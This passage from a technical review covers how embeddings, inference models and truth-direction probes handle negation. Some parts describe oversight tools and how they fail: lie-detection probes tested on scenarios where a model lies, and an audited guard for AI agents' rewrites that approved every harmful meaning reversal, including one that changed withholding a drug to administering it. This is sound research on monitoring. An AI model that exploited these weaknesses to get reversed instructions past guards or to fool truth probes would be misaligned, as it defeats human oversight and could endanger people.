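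Applying k negations multiplies the original value by (−μ)ᵏ. The sign is still logically correct, so without noise a probe with its threshold at zero would classify every sentence correctly. But four negations at μ = 0.6 leave only 13% of the original value, so a little noise could flip the result. Strict denial, as in "it is false that the pills are not poisonous", requires μ = 1.

Their main argument concerns how far the effect of "not" spreads. They examined a type of neural network, developed by Socher and colleagues, in which each word has both a vector v for its content and a matrix M for its effect on neighbouring words. With the nonlinear step removed, the network combines "not" with a word a as follows:

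content: M_not v_a + M_a v_not

effect: M_not + M_a

For the content of "not a" to equal J v_a for every word a, "not" must have no content of its own, so v_not = 0 and M_not = J. But "not blue" should affect its neighbours the same way "blue" does, since both describe things like cars. That requires M_not + M_a = M_a, so M_not = 0, which contradicts M_not = J.

In practice, the contradiction means that the reversal leaks. The matrix for "not blue" still contains J, so when the phrase combines with "car", J also reverses part of the meaning of "car". Hermann and colleagues describe the result as something that is not blue but is also not quite a car. Their remedy gives each word a number α that controls how much of its matrix passes to the combined phrase:

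effect: (α_not M_not + α_a M_a) / (α_not + α_a)

Setting α_not to zero lets "not" act only once, on the words in its scope. Hermann and colleagues did not test this on data. They proved the contradiction only for the network without its nonlinear step, although they argue that an ordinary nonlinear step would not resolve it. Still, any system that implements "not" as an operation has to apply it only to the right words.

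### Leaving alternatives open

Reflection suits properties with two opposite values. Colour has many values, so reversing "red" would give one opposite colour, although something that isn't red could be blue, green or white.

Lewis (2020), in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, represents a word as a matrix that covers all its instances, and defines its negation as

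not W = I − W

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the only things in the world are hamsters, guinea pigs and planets, and write down only the diagonals, in that order. "Hamster" is (1, 0, 0), so "not hamster" is (0, 1, 1), and negating again restores (1, 0, 0).

The operation also reverses entailment, as logical negation does. "Rodent" is (1, 1, 0), which is at least as large as "hamster" in every entry, so being a hamster implies being a rodent. "Not rodent" is (0, 0, 1), which is no larger than "not hamster" in any entry, so not being a rodent implies not being a hamster. Lewis proved that this reversal holds in general.

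Lewis tested whether the model could tell which sentence entails the other in pairs of two-word sentences, such as "summer finish" and "season end". When the model combined noun and verb by entrywise multiplication, the AUROC was 0.960 without negation, 0.931 with the verb negated, 0.950 with both words negated and 0.874 with only the noun negated. Comparing the nouns alone scored 0.92 to 0.93 in all four cases, so the test is weak evidence that the model combines negation with the rest of the sentence correctly. The theory also has a gap, because subtracting a matrix from I is not a linear operation (it turns a matrix of zeros into I), and Lewis notes that her version of the categorical model doesn't permit it.

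In the toy world, "not hamster" fits a guinea pig and a planet equally well. Shaikh, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Composing Conversational Negation*, observe that people find "This is not a hamster; this is a guinea pig" natural, but "This is not a hamster; this is a planet" odd. They therefore weight the logical negation by a context built from broader categories of the word, in which closer categories count for more. If "rodent" has weight 0.8 and "entity", which covers everything, has weight 0.2, the context is

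0.8 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 0.2)

Multiplying this by "not hamster", entry by entry, gives (0, 1, 0.2), which favours the guinea pig. *Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2021) reports experiments with nouns in which the rankings of alternatives produced by purely logical negation correlated negatively with human judgments. Shaikh and colleagues recount that adding context made the correlation positive.

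Negating a whole sentence adds another uncertainty, about which words the speaker means to deny. "Bob did not drive to Oxford by car" may mean that Alice drove, that Bob went to London or that he took a van. Shaikh and colleagues represent the negated sentence as a weighted mixture of all these readings. A sentence with n deniable words has 2ⁿ − 1 readings, so "Alice doesn't love Bob", which has three such words, has seven. Nearby sentences help set the weights. If "This is white wine" follows "This is not red wine", the speaker was denying "red", not "wine".

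"Do not mix these liquids indoors" may forbid mixing them at all or only mixing them inside. Logical negation of the full instruction doesn't determine which, and the choice can matter for safety.

### Quantifiers in tensors

*Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics* (Grefenstette, 2013) showed that tensors can reproduce all of predicate logic except quantifiers. Individuals are vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, predicates are matrices, and "not" is a matrix that swaps true and false. "And", "or" and "if … then" are tensors with three indices, two for the inputs and one for the output. These tensors also work on probabilities, so if two claims have probabilities p and q of being true, the tensor for "and" gives p × q.

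This scheme reduces "berry 1 is poisonous" to a truth value, which no longer shows which berry the sentence was about. Quantifiers need that information, so Grefenstette changed the predicates to return sets. Suppose the world contains two berries and a mushroom, and the first berry and the mushroom are poisonous. The set of berries is (1, 1, 0). Applying "poisonous" keeps only the poisonous members, which gives (1, 0, 0). "Some berry is poisonous" is true because the result isn't empty, and "every berry is poisonous" is false because the result differs from the set of berries.

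Neither of these final checks is linear. If "some" were linear and gave (1, 0), "true", for each of two poisonous berries alone, it would have to give (2, 0) for both together, when the right answer is still (1, 0). Grefenstette's own proof uses the empty set, represented by a vector of zeros. A linear map sends that vector to zeros, but "some" must return "false", (0, 1). The limit is mild in practice because a threshold on a count can decide both checks. Grefenstette's construction also leaves out quantifiers inside the scope of other quantifiers, as in "every guard missed some alarm".

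*A Generalised Quantifier Theory of Natural Language in Categorical Compositional Distributional Semantics* (Hedges and Sadrzadeh, 2016) makes quantifiers linear by giving every possible set of things its own coordinate. It builds on work by Barwise and Cooper, in which a quantifier turns the noun's set into a list of the sets that would make the sentence true. The world with two berries and a mushroom has eight possible sets, so a vector has eight coordinates. "Every" turns the set of berries into the sum of two coordinate vectors, one for {berry 1, berry 2} and one for {berry 1, berry 2, mushroom}. The model then finds the set of poisonous berries, here {berry 1}, and takes the dot product of its vector with the sum. This gives 0, so "every berry is poisonous" is false. "Some" produces a sum over six sets, including {berry 1}, so the dot product is 1 and "some berry is poisonous" is true.

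"Exactly one" works the same way, although a single threshold on a count can't decide it when there are two berries. Hedges and Sadrzadeh proved that their model always gives the same truth values as Barwise and Cooper's theory. "Only" falls outside that theory. Whether "Only berries are poisonous" is true depends on whether the mushroom is poisonous, but the model discards the mushroom when it restricts the poisonous things to berries.

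The linear version works because the vector for a set is no longer the sum of the vectors for its members, much as the extra coordinate a·n makes XOR linear. But each additional thing doubles the number of coordinates. The model that Wu and Wei probed has activations of 3,584 numbers, which is enough to represent every set drawn from 11 things in this way, but not from 12.

### Keeping two scopes apart

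Multiplying word vectors by position vectors can separate "not certain to hurt a child" from "certain not to hurt a child", which adding them can't do. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a structure as a set of roles and the fillers that occupy them. The tensor product f ⊗ r of a filler vector f and a role vector r is the table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. The vector for the whole structure is the sum of these tables.

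In the pill phrases, let the roles be the outermost, middle and innermost positions in the logical structure, with vectors r₁, r₂ and r₃:

not certain to hurt: not ⊗ r₁ + certain ⊗ r₂ + hurt ⊗ r₃

certain not to hurt: certain ⊗ r₁ + not ⊗ r₂ + hurt ⊗ r₃

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

(not − certain) ⊗ (r₁ − r₂)

which is zero only if the two words have the same vector or the two roles do. If each role has a single 1 in its own place, the structures look like this:

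| Word | Roles in "not certain to hurt" | Roles in "certain not to hurt" |
|---|---|---|
| not | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| certain | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

A linear probe can distinguish the two phrases using only the first number in the "not" row. Adding up each row discards the roles, and both phrases become the same vector, (1, 1, 1).

Smolensky shows that if a structure stays within a network's capacity, the network can recover each filler exactly. Beyond that point, accuracy declines gradually. The capacity needed is the number of entries in a filler times the number in a role. Fillers of 300 numbers and roles of 10 need 3,000, which would nearly fill an activation of 3,584. If a whole clause fills a role in a larger clause, the table gets a third index and grows to 30,000 entries, and one more level of nesting takes it to 300,000. A model that stores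 deep structures in a few thousand numbers must therefore compress them, which risks interference between bindings.

Another drawback of building sentences from tensor products, Grefenstette points out, is that sentences with different structures can end up in spaces of different sizes, so they can't be compared directly. The categorical model avoids this by using a sentence's structure to decide which function applies first, then keeping only the result. However, some words need very large representations. With 300 coordinates each for nouns and sentences, one transitive verb needs 27 million numbers.

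### What the theories leave to experiment

These constructions show that vectors can represent negation, quantifiers and scope, but not that training a network to predict text produces any of these constructions. Coecke and colleagues wrote the matrix for "not" by hand, and Grefenstette defined the logical tensors directly. Baroni and Zamparelli learned their matrices from text, but only for adjectives. Smolensky anticipated that networks might one day learn to represent language without being told how, and argued that researchers would still need to explain the learned representations.

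Such researchers should find different results depending on which of the four candidates for "not" a model uses. If the model adds a constant vector, the step from "poisonous" to "not poisonous" equals the step from "harmless" to "not harmless". If it reflects the value, the two steps point in opposite directions, (0, −2) and (0, 2). To distinguish these two operations, an experiment has to negate words like "harmless" as well as words for dangerous things, because both operations turn "poisonous" into (1, −1).

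## Negation in sentence embeddings and in inference models

Embedding models are a natural first place to look for the four candidate versions of "not", because they reduce a whole text to one vector. Search engines use these vectors to find passages that match a question, and other software uses them to check whether two texts mean the same thing. Developers usually build an embedding model from a language model by averaging its last-layer activations over all tokens or keeping only one token's. They then train the model further so that texts that belong together get similar vectors.

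The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

### Why a sentence lands near its own negation

Suppose an embedding has three coordinates. The first measures how much a text is about poison, the second measures how much it is about medical emergencies, and the third is +1 if the text affirms a danger and −1 if it denies one.

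| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach is poisonous. | (3, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Bleach is not poisonous. | (3, 0, −1) | 0.80 |
| Swallowing bleach is a medical emergency. | (2, 2, 1) | 0.74 |

The third coordinate separates the denial from the sentence that agrees, but the denial still scores higher because the topic coordinates are larger. Multiplying the third coordinate by 3 in every vector lowers the denial's score to 0 and raises the agreeing sentence's score to 0.86.

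Training tends to make the topic coordinates large. In contrastive training, a model receives a batch of matching pairs, such as questions with their answers or images with their captions, and learns to score each match above the mismatches in the batch. Most mismatches are about a different topic, so the model can detect them by topic alone. Negated captions can also train the model incorrectly. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is CLIP ideal?* that "An image without a turtle" is a true caption for any turtle-free image in the batch, but training treats all of those images as mismatches except the one paired with the caption.

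The scales people use to rate similarity also favour topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, notes that a standard scale gives 0.2 to sentences that share only a topic and 0.6 to roughly equivalent ones that differ in something important, and has no separate place for negation. Cao took sentence pairs rated on this scale, added a negated copy of each first sentence, and ran them through eight recent embedding models. Among pairs rated dissimilar (0 to 0.2), the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 99% of cases. Even among pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, it was closer to its negation about half the time. The partner was usually closer only among near-paraphrases, in 77% of cases.

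Part of this gap comes from wording. Negating a sentence usually adds or swaps a word, while paraphrasing replaces most of them. In the corpora built for *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and faithful rewrites about 0.06. On these pairs, the AUROC for recognising agreement was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, meaning that every reversal was rated more similar to the original than every rewrite was. When word overlap was matched, the same models ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and the two strongest told complete reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The samples are small, with ten pairs per condition, but they suggest that tests that don't control for word overlap exaggerate how poorly embeddings detect reversals.

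Deployed software has no such control either. Frias also audited a guard meant to detect when an AI agent's rewrite changes the meaning of an instruction. The guard accepted every rewrite, 56 harmful and 15 faithful. One harmful rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug into one to administer it, and its cosine with the original was 0.96, against a threshold of 0.60.

### Tests on text retrieval

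*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of passages that differ in a negation and little else. In one passage, steel replaced nickel in coins everywhere except the United States and Canada, and in its partner those two countries are included. For each passage, crowdworkers wrote a question that only that passage answers. A search model gets a pair right if it ranks the correct passage first for both questions. Guessing gets 25% of pairs right.

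No model that compares single vectors scored above 12%. Weller and colleagues found that most models ranked the same passage higher for both questions, which gets one question right but scores zero on the pair. The low scores therefore don't mean that the models reversed the meaning of negation. Cross-encoders, which read the question and passage together, did better because attention can compare the two texts word by word. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) reran the test and added newer models.

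| System | How it compares the texts | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 25% |
| multi-qa-mpnet, best single-vector model of 2023 | One vector each | 11.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | One vector each | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | One vector each | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-3B | Reads question and passage together | 50.6% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Reads question and passage together | 65.2% |
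| o3-mini, a reasoning model | Reads both passages in a prompt | 77.3% |

Single-vector models can score higher than 11% on NevIR. After van den Elsen and colleagues trained one such model, multi-qa-mpnet, on NevIR's own training pairs, it got about 50% right. But it didn't improve on a second negation test, with questions such as which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands, and it became worse at ordinary searches. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) takes a broader version of this approach, training text encoders on negated and hedged sentences written by a language model.

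Some of the remaining errors come from ambiguous or disputed labels in NevIR. In *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers checked 76 NevIR questions, called 19 ties, left four unresolved and disagreed with the official answer on five others. Bian and colleagues also placed the passages among other search results, so their scores can't be compared with those in the table. A ranking based mostly on single-vector similarity got 10.8% of pairs right. This rose to 59.0% when the language model Qwen3-14B read each of the top 20 passages together with the question and graded it, with the old ranking breaking ties.

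*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which a language model edited documents to support the opposite of an original claim, producing 63,372 pairs. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58% of pairs, a smaller model by Jina did so in 56%, and BM25, a formula that counts shared words, did so in 84%. BM25 does not represent meaning, so its advantage probably comes from edits that removed words in the query. Scoring the original higher is also not always desirable, because many queries only name a topic, which both documents cover equally.

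### Image–text models

OpenAI's CLIP and its descendants embed images and captions in one space, where the cosine between their embeddings measures how well a caption fits an image. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, which has 79,000 examples for testing such models on negation. In some, the model must find images from captions that also mention something absent, as in a beach with no people. In others, it must choose the right caption out of four that differ in what they affirm or deny.

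The best CLIP-type model answered 39% of the multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negated. When it was wrong, it typically chose a caption denying an object that was plainly in the picture, presumably because the caption named that object. Models with seven times as many parameters did no better. Two models for medical images scored 16 and 33 points lower when the options were the presence and absence of one lung condition instead of two different conditions.

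Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, measured the effect of the word "no". For each of many objects, they ranked photographs by similarity to a phrase such as "a dog" and again by similarity to its negation, "no dog". The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. When used to detect missing objects, queries like "no dog" had an AUROC of 0.11. Five versions of CLIP trained for negation or word order, including two trained on the NegBench team's negated captions, scored between 0.09 and 0.19. Computing the probability p that a dog is present and ranking images by 1 − p instead gives an AUROC of 0.89. The models recognise dogs well enough, but when the query is "no dog" they still usually rank images with dogs above images without them.

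*The Sound of Absence* (2026) found the same pattern in an audio model. Negating a sound moved the model's text embedding only 12% as far as replacing the sound with another. When a query named two sounds, moving the negation from one to the other also changed the embedding little (similarity 0.90). This amounts to a failure of scope, since the embedding records which sounds a query mentions much better than which one it excludes.

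### Does the geometry of cosine similarity rule out negation?

Kang and colleagues argue that no amount of training can repair such models, because no arrangement of vectors could satisfy some basic requirements of negation. Their proof assumes an idealised world:

- Images and texts are vectors of length 1, and the cosine is the only score.
- Each object, such as a dog, has one representative image and one text. No object is a kind of another, and there are at most as many objects as dimensions.
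- The encoders are perfect, so each vector can sit wherever is best.
- The vectors of different objects are evenly spread. With M objects, any two have a cosine of −1/(M − 1).

Kang and colleagues set three conditions. "No dog" should be less similar to "dog" than to any other text. An image of a dog should be less similar to "no dog" than to the text "cat". Finally, "no dog" should be more similar to "no cat" than "dog" is to "cat", because many images fit both negated texts, while none of the representative images fits both affirmative ones.

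In the proof, the vector for "no dog" is the one that maximizes the sum of its similarities to all other images minus its similarity to the dog image. That vector is −x, the reverse of the dog vector x. Reversing two vectors leaves the cosine between them unchanged, so "no dog" and "no cat" are as far apart as "dog" and "cat", which breaks the third condition.

The weak step is the maximisation. The conditions are inequalities, and a vector can satisfy them without making that total as large as possible. Take ten objects, so that any two have a cosine of −1/9, and let n be a direction at right angles to all of them. Ten evenly spread vectors occupy only nine dimensions, so n fits even in a space of ten. Let text and image vectors for the same object coincide, and define

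no x = −0.6x + 0.8n

which again has length 1.

| Similarity that should be lower | Similarity that should be higher |
|---|---|
| "dog" and "no dog": −0.60 | "cat" and "no dog": 0.07 |
| dog image and "no dog": −0.60 | dog image and "cat": −0.11 |
| "dog" and "cat": −0.11 | "no dog" and "no cat": 0.60 |

All three conditions hold. The first term penalises images of dogs, and the second gives all negated texts something in common. Kang and colleagues have therefore shown only that negation fails when it's done by reversing the whole vector. The same method failed earlier because it also reversed the topic.

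We can expect a solution because, for a fixed query, the cosine is a weighted sum of the image embedding's entries, so the query acts as a linear probe on images. "No dog" needs only a negative weight on dogs, which a text encoder with many nonlinear layers could in principle produce. *SpaceVLM* (2025) constructs such a vector by hand. It splits "A but not B" into two affirmative captions, embeds them separately, and uses the embeddings to compute a single direction for scoring images.

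*Know-Thy-Not* (2026) also claims that a single embedding cannot reject a concept. Its evidence concerns a method that projects the unwanted concept out of the query, which removes any preference for dogs but doesn't penalize them. The term −0.6x adds that penalty. *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023) gives an earlier impossibility proof, which requires an image to have a cosine of exactly 1 with every true description. A photograph of a dog on a beach would then force "a dog" and "a beach" to have the same vector. Few applications need a cosine of exactly 1, since a search only has to rank the right images first.

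Ordinary training won't necessarily find the solution, and the negation-trained versions of CLIP didn't. Kang and colleagues propose keeping a separate vector for each word and each image patch, and training a small network that takes the table of similarities between words and patches as input. On the two sets of photographs in NegBench, this raised accuracy from 42% to 49% on one and from 38% to 49% on the other.

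### Inference and monotonicity

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Many such inferences depend on whether a word is replaced with a more general or a more specific one.

| Premise | Hypothesis | New word | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child ate a mushroom. | The child ate a fungus. | More general | Yes |
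| The child ate a fungus. | The child ate a mushroom. | More specific | No |
| The child did not eat a mushroom. | The child did not eat a fungus. | More general | No |
| The child did not eat a fungus. | The child did not eat a mushroom. | More specific | Yes |

A context is upward monotone if replacing a word with a more general one keeps the sentence true, and downward monotone if replacing it with a more specific one does. Negation turns an upward monotone context into a downward monotone one, the reversal that Lewis built into her matrices. Let g be +1 if the new word is more general and −1 if it is more specific, and let n be +1 without a negation and −1 with one. The hypothesis follows when g·n = +1, which is again XOR. A model that ignores "not" will therefore get every negated example wrong.

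The older benchmarks gave models little reason to learn how negation works. Gururangan and colleagues reported in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that crowdworkers who had to write a contradiction often used words like "nobody" and "never". A classifier that saw only the hypothesis could pick the correct label out of three for about 67% of one large benchmark. Models could thus learn that "not" signals contradiction without learning what it does. Negation was also rare in the benchmarks, and Frias cites work by Hossain and colleagues showing that a model could ignore it and still score well. By contrast, van den Elsen and colleagues quote figures showing that between 9% and 32% of sentences in ordinary English text contain a negation.

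Geiger, Richardson and Potts tested the consequences in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020), using a dataset they built of examples like those about mushrooms. BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained on a standard benchmark, got 94% of the affirmative examples right but only 2% of the negated ones, as a model that ignores "not" would. After further training on negated examples, it got about 90% of new ones right.

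They then tested whether the retrained model followed the rule or a shortcut. They ran the model on two examples, copied an activation that might hold the relation between the two key words from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed as it should under the rule. For example, if the copied relation is "more general" and the receiving sentence is negated, the answer should become "doesn't follow". The model behaved this way throughout some subsets of the data but not the whole dataset, which is why their title includes the word "partially".

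*A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs* (Hartmann et al., 2021) contains pairs of examples with and without negation in English, Bulgarian, German, French and Chinese. Models that got the negated version right often failed on the version without negation, even when the negation did not change the correct answer. A correct answer on a negated example is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the model also gets the other version right.

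*Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences in Neural NLI* (Rozanova et al., 2022) trained probes on the internal representations of inference models to tell whether a word stands in an upward or a downward monotone context. The probes recovered little of this information from popular models with high benchmark scores. They recovered more from models given extra training on monotonicity, which also did better on difficult inferences.

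These results describe models from 2018 to 2022. General language models have since become much better at reading negation. For example, o3-mini, a model from early 2025, scored 77% on NevIR. Specialised inference models remain fragile. One that Frias tried as a replacement for cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of rewritten instructions and 0.53 on a set written separately. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 negated two-choice questions about images. All the model families did substantially worse than on the original questions, and accuracy first fell and then rose as models grew.

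### Absent, ignored or unused

A model can fail a negation test for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | What has gone wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The vector contains no trace of what the negation governs | Both texts have the same vector, or every reasonable readout fails |
| Ignored by the score | The vector contains it, but the cosine gives it too little weight | A different readout of the same vectors succeeds |
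| Decodable but unused | A probe can read it, but later layers don't act on it | Changing it inside the network leaves the output as it was |

A low score on NevIR fits either of the first two explanations. Weller and colleagues' observation that the vectors of the two passages are nearly identical also fits either one, because "nearly identical" means a high cosine, and cosine is the measure in doubt. Success after retraining doesn't show that the original vectors contained the information, since retraining changes the vectors.

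An average of fixed word vectors cannot show what a negation applies to, because it is identical for "not certain to hurt" and "certain not to hurt". The evidence that trained models lack this information is weaker. Alhamoud and colleagues found that ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained for negation, maps captions of the form "A but not B" to the same place, but they saw this in a two-dimensional projection, which can hide differences. The weak monotonicity signals that Rozanova and colleagues found also suggest that the information is missing, although a probe can miss information stored in another form.

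For simple negation in CLIP, the evidence favours the second diagnosis. Alshehri and colleagues split the vector for "no dog" into a multiple of the vector for "a dog" and a remainder at right angles to it. The whole vector ranked images without dogs above images with them only about 12% of the time, while the remainder alone did so 68% of the time. Giving the remainder more weight raised the whole vector's score to about 66%. The change from "dog" to "not dog" was also similar to the change for other objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. CLIP has something like the shared direction n from the counterexample, but too little of it to affect the ranking.

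"Neither A nor B" fails differently. The remainder ranked the correct images higher only 17% of the time, so giving it more weight ranks images of the excluded objects higher.

Text embeddings also show signs of the second failure. Cao gave more weight to the coordinates that best distinguish negations from paraphrases, which improved results on negation tasks without changing the embedding models. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) reports a similar pattern for emotional tone. A linear probe can detect positive or negative feeling in text embeddings, although cosine similarity largely fails to reflect it.

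The third diagnosis requires an intervention, and Marks's XOR experiments did not include one. Interventions have shown that models use the negation in a sentence itself. Geiger and colleagues showed this for parts of their dataset. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), steering the language model Qwen3-4B away from negation changed its translation of a Chinese sentence from "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion" to "We want to participate in the discussion", so the activations must have carried the negation in a form that later layers used.

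A pooled embedding is therefore weak evidence about the activations that safety probes read. If one token in 20 carries a polarity of +1 or −1 and the others carry none, averaging reduces its magnitude to 0.05, which will hardly affect a cosine similarity. Training for similarity may shrink it further. An embedding usually comes from the last layer, whereas a probe can read any layer and token, with its own learned weights. In the Qwen3 family, the embedding model barely distinguished documents from their negated versions, while Qwen3-14B, reading the question and passage together, handled most NevIR pairs, though the two models differ in size as well as training.

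Reading activations directly doesn't remove the problem. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a direction fitted to affirmative facts in a small language model classified 98% of new affirmative facts correctly but only 8% of negated ones. Missing information can't explain such a consistent reversal.

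## Truth directions and negated statements

Researchers have known since 2023 that a probe can detect truth well in affirmative statements but fail on negated ones. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes, in this case small neural networks, to judge from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They used 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. After training on five topics, the probes did fairly well on the sixth, which suggested that the model represents truth similarly across topics. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

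| Test statements | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Scientific facts, negated | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Scientific facts, negated, after adding negated company statements to the training data | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Company statements, affirmative | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Company statements, negated | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Company statements, negated, after adding negated facts to the training data | 57% | 63% | 60% |

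About half of the negated statements were true, so the probes mostly did worse than chance. Adding negations from the other topic to the training data raised their accuracy only slightly above chance, even though the training data now also included the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

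The probes in this result were four-layer networks with ReLU units, although people sometimes cite it as a failure of linear probes. The XOR proof covers only weighted sums, so it does not apply to them. The training data explain the failure better. The original datasets contained few negations, and the 550 negated company statements that Levinstein and Herrmann added made up only about 3% of the enlarged set. Even a more flexible probe is unlikely to learn what "not" does from examples that hardly ever contain it.

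### Training on statements with their opposites

Marks and Tegmark suggested that the probes might instead learn how closely the terms in a statement are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. A model could represent this association without representing whether the statement is true. In statements about cities, a close association means that an affirmative statement is true but a negated one is false.

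Negation can similarly reverse the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability a model assigns to it. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most likely country, although that makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and text probability was 0.85 across affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 across negated ones. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to tell likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. It did worse than chance at detecting truth on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

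To fix this, they trained probes on the affirmative and negated statements together, so that neither association nor text probability could predict the label. Probes trained on both kinds of city statement transferred better to other datasets, largely because they did better on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Training on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together also helped, even on datasets unrelated to size.

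Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. They prompted it to label statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" TRUE or FALSE, and shifted its activations along the probe's direction. On their scale, 0 means the shift has no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, shifting false statements toward true scored 0.58 with the difference-in-means direction from affirmative city statements, and 0.81 with the one from affirmative and negated statements together.

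This is good evidence that the directions affect the model's verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from truth value or from the strength of the association. All the statements in the intervention were affirmative, so raising either one should have the same effect. A direction taken from likely and unlikely text scored 0.68 in the same test.

### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

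In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed that models have two truth directions. The general truth direction separates true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated. The polarity-sensitive truth direction separates true from false affirmative statements and gives reversed results on negated ones. They found both directions in models from several families, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

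Let t be +1 if the whole statement is true and −1 if it is false. As before, n stands for polarity and a for the truth of the base proposition. Subtract from each activation the average for its topic and polarity, and describe what remains as

h = t·g + a·s

where g is the general direction and s the polarity-sensitive one. Since a equals t·n, the two terms agree on affirmative statements and disagree on negated ones. The direction s is therefore a direction for the truth of the base proposition, which Marks's XOR experiments also found. Some researchers call s the "polarity direction", which is misleading, because a direction that carried only polarity would give every affirmative statement the same score.

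The vectors g and s are easy to estimate. Half the difference in means between true and false statements is g + s for affirmative statements and g − s for negated ones. Half the sum of these two vectors is g, and half their difference is s.

Bürger and colleagues' classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), keeps only g from this pair. It learns a separate direction that predicts whether a statement is affirmative or negated, then fits a logistic regression to the two resulting scores. The polarity score lets the classifier use a different threshold for negated statements while the whole procedure remains linear.

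TTPD classified 94% of simple factual statements correctly. Bürger and colleagues also tested it on 52 scenarios in which a model either lies or answers honestly, and it scored 93.8 ± 1.5%. In an earlier version of that test, it scored 95 ± 2%, compared with 79 ± 8% for ordinary logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction in unlabeled pairs of opposite statements.

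The general direction also works in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small model from *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* in which a direction fitted to affirmative facts reversed true and false on negated ones. At the same layer, the general direction reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the negated facts. The study then looked for the main direction in which paired true and false statements differed, using both affirmative and negated pairs without labeling which were which. The result was almost parallel to s (cosine 0.96) and had little overlap with g (0.16). In that model, the truth of the base proposition was much more prominent than the truth of the sentence.

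### Why a probe can succeed, guess or invert

As the discussion of Marks's experiments explained, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences may learn the truth of the base proposition, the truth of the sentence or a mixture. The two directions show what any such mixture does on negated statements. Let the probe have weights w, and write β = w·g and α = w·s for how strongly it responds to each direction. Its score, apart from a constant, is

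score = β·t + α·a

For affirmative statements a = t, and for negated ones a = −t, so:

affirmative: t(β + α)

negated: t(β − α)

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if β is larger than α, performs at chance if they are equal, and ranks them backwards if α is larger. Affirmative data determine only the sum β + α.

A probe's performance on affirmative statements is a poor guide to its performance on negated ones. For example, suppose the scores include normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe with β = 1.2 and α = 0.8 then has an AUROC of 0.998 on affirmative statements and 0.71 on negated ones. If the two weights are swapped, the affirmative AUROC is still 0.998, but the negated AUROC falls to 0.29.

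Training the probe on both affirmative and negated statements solves this problem if g and s point in different directions. The probe then has to satisfy both β + α > 0 and β − α > 0. Weights at right angles to s can satisfy both conditions because they make α zero.

If w is the difference in means from affirmative statements, it is proportional to g + s. The outcome then depends only on the length of g relative to s, the ratio called r earlier:

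β − α = (g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

The same product determines the angle between the direction that separates affirmative statements and the one that separates negated statements.

| Longer vector | Directions from affirmative and from negated statements | Affirmative-trained probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| s, by far | Nearly opposite | Inverts |
| Neither | At right angles | Guesses |
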